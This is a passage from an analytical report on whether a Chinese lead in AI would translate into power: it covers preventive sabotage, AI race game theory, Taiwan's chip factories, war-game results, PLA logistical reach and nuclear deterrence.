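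It would also be hard to tell how close China was. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic because they think a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But that is less likely to work against a secret military project, which would presumably take more care.

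China could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and still leave the project vulnerable to insiders and hackers. Dispersal seems a bigger problem for an attacker than burial. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, and at one byte each they would fit on a single hard drive. Bombing the data centre after training would not destroy copies stored elsewhere, though it would leave fewer chips to run them. Dozens of Chinese companies are also building competitive models, so an attacker might not know which data centre to target.

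The last problem is escalation. In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme but decided against it, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. Today it can, and it could also strike American data centres, which nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think that if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly, leaders might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Sabotage seems more likely to shorten a Chinese lead than the threat of sabotage is to prevent one.

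### When racing or attacking first makes sense

In some models, states should race even though racing is dangerous for everyone. The second column below shows the payoffs Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent this usual view; only the order of the numbers matters. The third column adjusts the payoffs to reflect their argument that racing makes catastrophes more likely, and the last column changes one more number for illustration.

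| Outcome for one country | Usual view | Racing adds risk | Second place is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the second and third columns, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In the last column, a country still gains by racing if its rival holds back, but it does better to hold back if its rival races.

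Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two rivals decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, which may cause a catastrophe that hurts both equally. In simplified form, let $p$ be the chance of catastrophe, $D$ its cost to each side, $V$ the prize for coming first and $S$ the value of coming second. The advantage of coming first is then

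$$[(1-p)V - pD] - [(1-p)S - pD] = (1-p)(V-S).$$

The severity of the catastrophe, $D$, cancels out, so a worse catastrophe does not discourage either side from going first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which both sides rush ahead despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as $D$ rises.

The result depends on $S$ being about zero, which Tan justifies by assuming that the winner would end the loser's sovereignty. As $S$ approaches $V$, the reason to hurry disappears, and Tan shows that sharing enough of the prize eliminates the suicide region. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first, but the two sides make that choice before the race begins.

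The United States would probably keep considerable power if it came second to China in AI. It would still have its allies, its chips and, unless AI could neutralise them, its nuclear weapons, and it might catch up within months. Complete Chinese dominance would be a reasonable assumption only if China's lead widened by itself or was already enormous.

The case for a preventive attack depends on the same assumption. If domination by China and nuclear war were equally bad, an attack would make sense only if it reduced the chance of domination by more than it increased the chance of nuclear war. A strike that delayed China by a few months would often not achieve this. But a Chinese lead might provoke an attack if rival leaders believed it was overwhelming, even if they were wrong. Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a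 large share of the world's advanced chips.

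## Control of Taiwan and its chip factories

Taiwan appears in two arguments about a Chinese lead in AI. In one, taking Taiwan gives China the lead, because American AI companies would lose most of their new chips. In the other, China already has the lead, uses it to win Taiwan, and can then put more pressure on countries further away. The two arguments don't form a single sequence, because the first requires China to take Taiwan without the advantage of an AI lead. If China already led, it would need Taiwan's chips much less, though it might still want to keep them from its rivals.

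China could gain three things from Taiwan. It could cut off other countries' supply of Taiwanese chips, and missiles would be enough for that. It could gain a base on the first island chain, with open ocean to the east, which would require holding the island but not the factories. It could also gain working chip factories, but this is the hardest because China would need the factories undamaged and the cooperation of foreign suppliers.

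### How much AI depends on Taiwan

TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Taiwan had 62 per cent of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, in 2024. This figure is probably lower because it covers a wider range of chips. The 90 per cent figure is the better guide for AI, since Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely on TSMC for their main AI processors.

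AI processors also need packaging, which joins them to stacks of fast memory, and nearly every major AI chip uses a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. The memory comes from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and from the American company Micron, which makes some of it in Taiwan. Much of the memory industry could therefore keep producing if Taiwan were lost, but there would be few AI processors to use its memory.

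The American government has pushed TSMC to build in Arizona, where its first plant makes 4-nanometre chips (smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing processes). The second should start mass-producing 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call. A third should start receiving machines in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). On 4 December TSMC broke ground on another plant at an event attended by the head of AMD (AMD, 2026). The full plan is for ten chip plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, at a cost of $265 billion, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026).

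But TSMC is expanding faster at home. It plans 13 new chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, and is increasing production of its newest, 2-nanometre chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. In 2025 it expected Arizona to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips once six plants there were finished. Chips made in Arizona have also had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing, according to the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

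*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) judged that the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. TSMC has since brought its second Arizona plant forward slightly, but the company's construction schedule there already ran past 2030 before this year's expansion, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. The early 2030s therefore look like a safer guess for when the United States could reach that independence.

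### What losing the chips would do

If chip supplies from Taiwan stopped, existing data centres would keep running, but the United States would lose future growth in computing power. CNAS says that production of AI compute has been more than tripling every year. At exactly threefold growth, each year's output is twice everything made before it, so losing one year of production would mean losing more compute than all the AI chips already in use provide. Growth can't stay that fast for long, because AI orders are already running into the limits of TSMC's factories.

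It would still take China years to catch up in compute. Suppose US-aligned states hold ten times as much as China and add none, while China's stock grows by 50 per cent a year. China draws level after $t$ years, where $1.5^t = 10$, so

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.5} \approx 5.7.$$

If China's stock doubles every year, it takes 3.3 years.

These numbers are only illustrative. The assumption that US-aligned states add nothing to their stock is too pessimistic, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC's Arizona plant all make advanced chips outside Taiwan. If the US-aligned stock grows at a rate $a$ and China's at a rate $c$, the time to parity becomes $\ln 10 / \ln\frac{1+c}{1+a}$.

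| Yearly growth of US-aligned compute | China grows 50% a year | China doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 7.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 20% | 10.3 years | 4.5 years |

Chip output outside Taiwan matters most if China is growing slowly. CNAS says new factories take two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so a few replacements might then open before China reached parity. But a war could also disrupt production in South Korea and Japan, and the factories in Arizona would still need memory chips from Asia.

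The example also favours China by assuming that China's growth would survive the war. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to leave Chinese manufacturers about 30 per cent short of chips. Chinese AI companies would presumably also lose access to the American chips they rent in foreign data centres.

Chinese models are only months behind today with far fewer chips, so China might take the lead in frontier AI well before its compute caught up. If it already had that lead, denying American companies new chips from Taiwan could help preserve it. Those companies would have to catch up using roughly the chips they already had, and a lead of months might become one of years.

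### Whether China could run captured factories

A captured chip factory would need constant outside help. TSMC makes its most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason suggest that ASML's advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable the machines remotely. It is unclear whether engineers on site could reverse a remote shutdown, but they would still need ASML's spare parts.

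Other machines that TSMC can't replace come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The light-sensitive chemicals that carry the chip patterns come largely from Japan. China could replace TSMC's customers more easily than its suppliers, since Huawei was one of the largest customers until American rules stopped TSMC from supplying it in 2020.

China would also need the factories' staff to cooperate. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, point out that it is much harder to make people do something well than to stop them from doing it. Engineers could refuse to work or quietly damage equipment, and even slight carelessness would ruin many chips. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable". Liu had an obvious motive to deter Beijing, but the factories' reliance on outside suppliers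 supports his claim.

Collins and Erickson are more worried about a takeover without an invasion. In their scenario, set in 2027, Chinese live-fire exercises drive away shipping and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island if Taiwan accepts. Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely, but it would avoid many of the problems of capture by force, because the factories would be intact and most of the staff would still be at work. The United States and its allies could stop supplying the factories, but that would also cut off the chips their own economies depend on. After an invasion they would probably have lost those chips already, so an embargo would do them much less additional harm.

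A lead in AI might help China somewhat with captured factories. For example, China might use AI to work out how to repair a machine without the manufacturer's help. But it would still need to make the parts, some of which are among the most precise objects made. China might manage this eventually, probably for older processes first. By then TSMC's competitors and its plants abroad would be making more advanced chips.

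### Whether to destroy the factories

Some Americans want to keep China from ever controlling Taiwan's chip factories. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal proposed deterring an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later made a similar case, comparing the destruction of the factories to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany in 1940.

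*Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, replies that China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips and would want it just as much without them. Talk of destroying the island's best-known industry also helps Chinese propaganda, and in early 2023 Chinese state media were discussing an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan." The paper's main argument is that the United States could make the factories useless to China by withholding machines and support.

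Yadav and Reason also doubt that the threat is credible. They prefer sabotage of critical equipment, such as the patterned plates used to print chips. Evacuating the most important engineers would be harder, because someone would have to identify them during a war, and some might not want to leave.

The disagreement is mostly about whether an embargo would hold. If it would, destroying the factories gains very little and turns a temporary loss of chips into a lasting one for both the United States and China. The case for destruction is stronger if allies would give in and keep supplying a Chinese-owned TSMC, as Collins and Erickson fear. Even then, disabling the machines or removing essential parts would prevent most of the harm and leave a chance of restarting them.

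### Invasion, blockade, quarantine and pressure

*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Players moved the forces, and rules based on past landings and weapons data determined the results. The United States, Japan and Taiwan defeated the invasion in most games, but China won when Taiwan fought alone. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and about 3,200 Americans died in three weeks. China lost roughly 138 major ships, 155 combat aircraft and 10,000 troops.

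In *Lights Out?* (2025), CSIS ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, ranging from coast guard boardings to open war. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point, with natural gas running out in about ten days, coal in seven weeks and oil in 20 weeks. Convoys could keep the island supplied, but they would lose ships and lives. The fighting was also hard to limit once it started.

Neither set of games included a Chinese lead in AI. Better AI could help the PLA find ships, coordinate missiles and drones, and break into Taiwan's networks, which might matter a lot in a war whose outcome depends on the first few weeks. But it wouldn't give China more landing ships or make them harder to sink. The invasion games are also nearly four years old, and China has built many ships and missiles since then.

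In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics estimated what a conflict would cost in its first year:

| Scenario | Loss to China's GDP | Loss to US GDP | Loss to world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between the US and China | 11% | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| Full blockade | 8.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Higher tensions | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, more than either the 2007–09 financial crisis or the pandemic, and shrink Taiwan's economy by 40 per cent. These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions in its economic model, which are that the war lasts a year, stays in the Asia-Pacific and doesn't involve nuclear weapons, and that output in industries that use chips falls in line with the chip supply. Stockpiles could reduce the losses, while a complete halt in those industries would push the world's loss above 15 per cent of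 GDP.

In all three scenarios, China loses a larger share of its economy than the United States does. The chip shortage is worse outside China, where production of advanced electronics falls by 75 per cent in the war scenario, but the collapse in trade hurts China more. Denial would therefore be a very expensive way for China to slow American AI.

A quarantine would take fewer resources and be more ambiguous. Chinese coast guard ships could demand customs inspections, or make planes land in China before continuing to Taiwan. The United States would then have to decide whether to use force first, against a measure that China could relax or tighten from day to day. China might also let chips through to countries that cooperated and delay them for others. That would give it leverage over countries far from Asia without destroying anything, but only as long as other governments tolerated the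 inspections.

Of China's options, political pressure requires the fewest resources and carries the least risk, but it has not been working. In a 2024 survey by Taiwan's Academia Sinica, only 12.5 per cent of people considered China trustworthy. *Averting War* (Anders, Chen-Wernick and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which a majority of people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese rather than as Chinese or both. Pressure might work better if most people in Taiwan came to believe that the United States would not or could not help, and a clear Chinese lead in AI might encourage that belief.

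### When the silicon shield becomes a target

Taiwan's chip industry is called its "silicon shield" because it supposedly deters China from starting a war that would cut off China's own supply of chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the industry could now make an attack more likely. American export controls have already cut China off from the most advanced Taiwanese chips, so China has less to lose from a war, while American AI depends on those chips as much as ever. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable AI advantage, attacking Taiwan might look like the best way to prevent it. They would also have a reason to hurry, because an attack would hurt American AI less once the new plants abroad were running.

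This argument concerns a war that an American lead in AI could cause, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't claim that such a war is likely. They expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decision, and they mention China's weak economy, doubts about the PLA and the possibility that Chinese leaders think artificial general intelligence is hype. A China that already led in AI would not have this reason to attack, but it might have another, which is to protect its lead.

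Thompson makes a similar argument and notes that China could destroy the factories with missiles, without invading. He would reduce the danger by letting China buy Nvidia chips and letting companies like Huawei order from TSMC, so that China stays dependent on Taiwan. CNAS opposes such exports because every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. Thompson's policy would probably make an attack less tempting, but it would also give China more of the compute it needs to take the lead.

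Xi Jinping has ordered China's military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and many discussions therefore treat that year as the likely date of an attack. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that the order did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) calls the countdown to 2027 a mirage. Taiwan was not among the main subjects when Xi and President Trump met in Washington in September. Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, is building railways, industrial parks and an airport three kilometres from the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen.

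The construction is weak evidence that war is not imminent, since a government can build airports without having ruled out a war, and armies can use them. But Bloomberg Economics also thinks war is not imminent, and considers a further rise in tensions the most likely of its five scenarios. The order gives the PLA until 2027 to prepare, but nothing public suggests that Xi has set a date for using force.

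### What control of Taiwan would leave undone

Taking Taiwan would improve China's military position. In *Then What?* (2022), the political scientists Brendan Green and Caitlin Talmadge argue that the island is especially valuable for submarines and underwater sensors, which could help China find American ships in the Philippine Sea. That would matter much more in a war near Japan or the Philippines than in one farther away. Guam is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan's east coast, which is only about 200 miles closer than the Chinese mainland.

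China would also have to govern 23 million people, most of whom don't want it to. At Quinlivan's ratio for hostile populations, that would take 460,000 soldiers or police. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes a 2024 paper in which scholars at a think tank in Xiamen called for a shadow government to prepare for the takeover. In the paper, which soon disappeared from the Chinese internet, the scholars admitted that opposition to unification had deepened and that many Chinese officials understood little about Taiwan.

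About 1.3 million adults in Taiwan support an immediate declaration of independence, and about 6.5 million people identify with the governing Democratic Progressive Party. Blanchette and McGregor expect that people with such views would risk losing their jobs or political rights, or going to prison, under Chinese rule. China used repression on this scale in Xinjiang, where it detained as many as one million people from 2017 onwards. AI surveillance could help China repress people in Taiwan, but it would not help persuade engineers there to do their best work. China might therefore have to choose between treating Taiwan as a security problem and keeping Taiwan's industries competitive.

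Sanctions would probably be severe at first. Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would end all trade between China and the United States and that American allies would impose tariffs of 50 per cent on Chinese goods. Yadav and Reason doubt that governments would keep up such expensive measures for long. Western governments' reluctance to block Russian oil exports after the invasion of Ukraine lends that view some support. Restrictions on chip technology might last longer, since the United States has kept them on China for years in peacetime. Bloomberg Economics thinks Washington might extend them to Taiwan even if the island unified with China peacefully.

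The response of China's neighbours could limit its gains more than anything else. Japan's westernmost inhabited island is about 70 miles from Taiwan. Japan decided in 2022 to raise its defence spending to about 2 per cent of GDP by 2027, and the fall of Taiwan would give it a strong reason to spend much more. Japan also owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and could probably build nuclear weapons if it no longer trusted American protection. In polls, most South Koreans regularly support having nuclear weapons too.

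Fear could also push smaller countries to come to terms with China, especially if the United States had stayed out of the war. Japan and South Korea are rich enough to refuse. If either responded by building nuclear weapons, China would have a new nuclear power next door.

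## Chinese military reach beyond the Western Pacific

Even if China held Taiwan, most of the world would be too far away for Chinese forces to threaten seriously. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimates that Chinese strikes would probably be effective to about 1,700 to 2,300 miles from the mainland. That is roughly as far as Guam, and well short of Hawaii or Sydney.

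### Why forces weaken with distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding described a "loss-of-strength gradient", meaning that the further from home a state fights, the more of its strength it uses getting and staying there. China's J-16 fighter can fly out about 600 miles, fight and return. To go further it needs tanker aircraft, which need airfields of their own and are easy to shoot down. When Britain bombed the Falkland Islands' airfield in 1982 from Ascension Island, almost 4,000 miles away, it used 11 tankers to get one bomber there and back.

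Ships can go further than aircraft, but they need fuel, ammunition and repairs. As a rule of thumb, a navy needs about three ships to keep one in distant waters, because the others are travelling, training or in dock. China has far less of the equipment for this kind of war than the United States (the figures are approximate and date from 2024 to 2026):

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 3 | 11 |
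| Ships that resupply warships at sea | 12 | 30 |
| Tanker aircraft | a few dozen | 450 |
| Heavy transport aircraft | 100 | 275 |
| Overseas bases | 2 | at least 128 |

China has two overseas military bases. One is in Djibouti, at the mouth of the Red Sea, and the other, at Ream in Cambodia, opened in April 2025. Cambodia denies that China can station forces at Ream, but two Chinese warships were there continuously before the base opened. The US Department of Defense thinks China has probably considered bases in 20 other countries, including Pakistan, Tanzania and Cuba, and Gabon's president has confirmed China's interest in a base in his country. The Department expects potential host countries to worry about their sovereignty and their relations with the United States.

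Chinese companies own or operate terminals in almost a hundred foreign ports, where Chinese warships can buy fuel in peacetime. In a war, the host government would have to decide whether to let them in and risk becoming a target. PLA logistics are mainly meant to support fighting on China's periphery, as Garafola (2024) told a US congressional commission.

China's missiles can fly further than its forces can reliably aim them at moving ships. The naval scholar Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that the DF-27, with a range of about 3,100 to 5,000 miles, can attack ships and targets on land. But a missile might take roughly 25 minutes to fly 4,000 miles, and in that time a warship at full speed moves about 14 miles. To hit the ship, Chinese forces have to find it, track it and send the missile corrections in flight.

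### An untested force

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Since 2018, the PLA's own newspaper has called the effects of this gap "peace disease", according to *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋 CSIS：解放軍「和平病」削弱實戰能力* (吳 2026). In November, CSIS published a study of the problem, *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026). It draws on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land, as well as Chinese and other documents.

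The PLA is expected to struggle to sustain operations far from home because it has few overseas bases and limited airlift and sealift. Submarine warfare, including the hunt for enemy submarines, has been called its navy's "Achilles' heel". The navy is working on this weakness, but it is a serious one for a fleet that would have to protect supply ships across thousands of miles of ocean.

The PLA has other weaknesses that would also matter close to home. Each unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who could disagree in a crisis. The army, navy, air force and rocket force have little practice fighting together, and the PLA may be slow to hit targets it has not planned for. Corruption has led to defective equipment, falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records. Some Chinese studies call heavily scripted pilot training "nanny-style" (Ma, 2026, *China's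 military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*).

The interviews are useful because these operators have seen the PLA up close. But they have seen it only in peacetime, and they all come from places that have disputes with China or are preparing to fight it. Jones and colleagues also deliberately looked for weaknesses, because they think most studies concentrate on strengths. They find that China has improved "almost across the board", and note that any military, including America's, would have serious trouble in a war against another major power.

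*The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (Heath, 2025) is more sceptical and argues that the PLA focuses mainly on keeping the Communist Party in power. But *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes simultaneous disruption and progress. By 2025, eight of the 42 military members chosen for the party's Central Committee in 2022 had lost their posts or were under investigation, yet the PLA kept moving towards its 2027 goals. The purges could even help in the long run if they reduce corruption.

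### Spending and shipbuilding

China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the United States, according to an estimate by the consultancy Long Term Strategy Group reported in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The consultancy thinks China first moved ahead in 2022.

The United States still spends far more in total, with $954 billion in 2025 compared with China's $336 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*. The largest part of the American budget goes to operations and upkeep, including much of what keeps forces working far from home. Weapons also last for decades, so a small Chinese lead in yearly purchases changes the overall balance slowly. But China can concentrate its forces in one region, while the United States spreads its own around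 the world.

China's navy has more than 400 ships, about a third more than the American fleet, although American ships are larger on average. The 200-fold advantage in shipbuilding that Campbell and Doshi cite is mostly in merchant ships. China's lead in warships is much smaller but still large. It launched 157 between 2014 and 2023, while the United States launched 67. China's merchant shipyards could also help it build supply ships and repair damaged vessels.

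The Department of Defense expects China to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035. If it takes three carriers to keep one deployed, China could then keep about three in distant waters. According to a US Air Force report quoted by The Washington Times (2026), China is already "on the cusp" of having carrier aviation that can support sustained operations far from land. China's navy has also run anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden since 2008, giving thousands of sailors experience of long voyages, though not of fighting.

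Most of the PLA's activity is still closer to China. According to Yang's *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (2026), activity in the Western Pacific increased sharply in October and November, probably because several operations overlapped.

### Which limits AI could relax

AI would probably extend China's reach most by improving its targeting. China has more than 500 satellites that can watch the Earth's surface, and AI could search their images for ships, predict where each ship will go and choose a missile to attack it. This could narrow the gap between the range of Chinese missiles and the distance at which they can hit a moving target. AI would also help China attack targets it hadn't planned for, which Jones and colleagues consider a Chinese weakness. American forces could respond with decoys, jamming and attacks on the satellites.

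Autonomous vessels would also help China. They have no crew to feed or rest, and China could accept losing more of them than crewed ships. Underwater drones might make up for some of China's weakness in submarine warfare. But autonomous vessels still need fuel, and nobody is on board to make repairs. Jones and colleagues want the United States and its allies to build cheap underwater drones faster too, so China would not be the only country to benefit.

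Small drones are cheap, but most have short ranges, so an attacker has to bring them close to the target. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian airfields as far away as Siberia, using 117 drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. China could try something similar with shipping containers, which reach almost every port in the world. Such an attack would work best as a surprise at the start of a war, and governments would search Chinese cargo much more carefully afterwards.

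*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns lessons about drones from the war in Ukraine into training, purchases and changes to its units. The Department of Defense found that in 2024 the AI in Chinese weapons was still modest, and that most of the unmanned systems on display needed people to steer them or set their targets in advance. AI can improve a lot in two years, so the PLA's systems may now be much more capable.

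AI could also speed up weapons design. China flew two next-generation fighter prototypes in December 2024, and the Department of Defense expects such aircraft to be in service by 2035. Better AI might save years of design work on later aircraft, but testing and production would probably still take longer than China's AI lead lasted.

AI's benefits for planning are more mixed. AI could schedule repairs and deliveries for a distant fleet better than human staff, but its plans would be wrong if the maintenance records were falsified. Sensors on the equipment could catch some of the fraud. Simulations could give commanders more realistic practice than scripted exercises, although nobody would know how realistic until a war. AI would save little time if a commander and a political commissar both had to approve its recommendations.

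AI would help China least with bases and fuel. A better model can find a shorter route for a tanker, but a destroyer still burns hundreds of tonnes of fuel on a long voyage. AI also can't make Kenya or Pakistan willing to risk American missile strikes by hosting Chinese warships, unless dependence on Chinese technology makes those governments easier to persuade.

### An example: closing the Bab el-Mandeb

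China could try to put pressure on Europe by closing the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait between Yemen and Djibouti that leads to the Suez Canal. The strait is about 18 miles wide, and China has a base about 70 miles away in Djibouti. From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, attacked ships there with missiles and drones, and trade through the canal fell by about half within months. Because they controlled the coast, they could do this without a real navy or a lead in AI.

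AI would help China with the first steps. It could track every ship approaching the strait, identify who owned the ship and its cargo, and let friendly countries' ships through. It could also guide the attacks. China's DF-27 missile could reach the strait from Kashgar in western China, about 2,700 miles away, so China could attack ships there without sending a fleet. But such missiles are expensive, they would have to fly over other countries, and the United States might mistake one for a nuclear missile.

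Mines would be a cheaper option. In 1984 mines damaged about 19 ships in and around the Red Sea, and investigators suspected that a single Libyan cargo ship had laid them. Mines that use AI to recognise particular ships could be more selective and harder to clear. China could probably use mines to disrupt shipping in the strait for some weeks.

Keeping the strait closed for months would be much harder. Other navies would try to clear the mines, and China would need warships to stop them. The voyage from southern China is about 5,700 miles, or 12 days at 18 knots. Keeping ten warships near the strait would occupy about 30 in total, along with many of China's dozen or so supply ships. Their route would pass India, whose navy and aircraft could attack them if India joined the war. China's base in Djibouti would help little, because the United States, France and Japan also have bases there, and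 the American one is only a few miles away. Djibouti's government might also order the Chinese to leave.

The closure would also hurt China. Its exports to Europe normally use the same strait, and its enemies could stop tankers carrying Middle Eastern oil to China. European trade could go around Africa, which adds about ten days to the voyage and raises costs. China would gain some leverage over Europe, but probably not enough to make European governments give in on anything they considered vital.

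### How Asian states are responding

China's stronger neighbours are already arming. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), India, Japan, South Korea and Australia together spent about $223 billion on defence in 2024, roughly 70 per cent of its estimate for China.

| Country | Spending in 2024 | Defence treaty with the US | Relevant bases and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
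| India | $86 billion | No | Bases on islands near the western end of the Malacca Strait |
| Japan | $55 billion | Yes | Buying 400 American Tomahawk missiles |
| South Korea | $48 billion | Yes | Plans nuclear-powered submarines, with US approval |
| Australia | $34 billion | Yes | US submarines to rotate through a base near Perth from 2027 |
| Philippines | about $6 billion | Yes | Nine sites open to US forces |

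Japan brought forward its target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence by two years, to the budget year that ended in March 2026. *China & Taiwan Update, September 22, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that Japan may also be considering nuclear propulsion for its future submarines. Such submarines can stay underwater far longer than Japan's present ones and would threaten Chinese ships well beyond the first island chain.

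These countries are also making agreements with each other. Since September 2025, an agreement has allowed Japanese and Philippine forces to train in each other's countries, and Australia has chosen a Japanese design for its new frigates. In October 2025, Australia signed a mutual defence treaty with Papua New Guinea, where the Department of Defense thinks China has considered a base.

The combined figures overstate how much resistance China would face in any one war. South Korea has to watch North Korea, and India has fought China over their border but has no obligation to defend Japan. In October 2024 India and China agreed to pull back troops from their remaining border standoffs. Only the United States has defence treaties with most of these countries and enough forces to connect their efforts.

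American commitment therefore matters, and allies have reasons to doubt it. In 2025 the Trump administration put tariffs on its Asian allies and spent months reviewing the plan to sell submarines to Australia before endorsing it. In the preface to its report, the Department of Defense calls American interests in the region "fundamental" but also "scoped and reasonable", and describes relations with China as the strongest in many years. It also promises to stop any country from dominating American allies. Japan and Australia might arm faster if they doubt this promise, but the Philippines can't afford to replace American protection.

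### Whether defeat in the Western Pacific would break US alliances

China might not need to fight far from home if a victory nearby made distant countries give up on the United States. In *The Strategy of Denial* (2021), Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, argues that China could take on the members of an opposing coalition one at a time. If the United States failed to protect one of them, the others would have more reason to make their own deals with Beijing. Once the coalition collapsed, China would dominate the world's largest economic region and could use its markets to pressure other countries.

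Other scholars doubt that the collapse of one alliance leads to the collapse of others. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press studied crises from the 1930s to the 1960s and found that leaders judged threats mainly by an opponent's current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. After South Vietnam fell in 1975, Thailand asked American troops to leave, but Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries remained allies. Finland and Sweden joined NATO after the United States withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021.

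Press's argument is less reassuring if the defeat is large. If the United States lost much of its fleet and its bases in Japan, allies in Asia would have good reason to doubt its power as well as its promises. European allies would judge it mostly by whether it could still help them against Russia, and that depends more on armies and aircraft in Europe than on ships in the Pacific. They might decide to rely more on themselves, which would weaken American influence without giving China control over them.

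A victory of this kind would extend China's military reach more than AI alone would. If Japan and South Korea came to terms with China, the PLA could send more of its forces to distant seas, and perhaps repair its ships in Japanese and Korean ports. China, Japan and South Korea together build more than 90 per cent of the world's merchant ships, so the United States would also struggle to replace its losses. Even then, China would need years to build up the supply ships and distant bases it lacks today.

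## Nuclear deterrence and the survival of American retaliatory forces

China could not dictate to the United States even after defeating Taiwan and Japan, because American nuclear weapons could still destroy Chinese cities. To gain the clear nuclear superiority that Mearsheimer considers necessary for global dominance, China would need AI to help it prevent the United States from retaliating.

### Why retaliation limits what a stronger state can demand

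A country has a secure second strike when enough of its nuclear weapons would survive any attack to do terrible damage in return. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained the consequences in an interview with 80,000 Hours. When neither country has nuclear weapons, the stronger one can threaten to fight and win. But if its opponent has a secure second strike, it could lose its cities even if it won every battle. The outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers therefore depends more on which side will accept the greater risk of nuclear war, usually the one with more at stake.

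Nuclear deterrence protects weaker countries when their territory or government is in danger. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output. Yet the United States has had little success in making either Russia or North Korea give up anything it considers vital.

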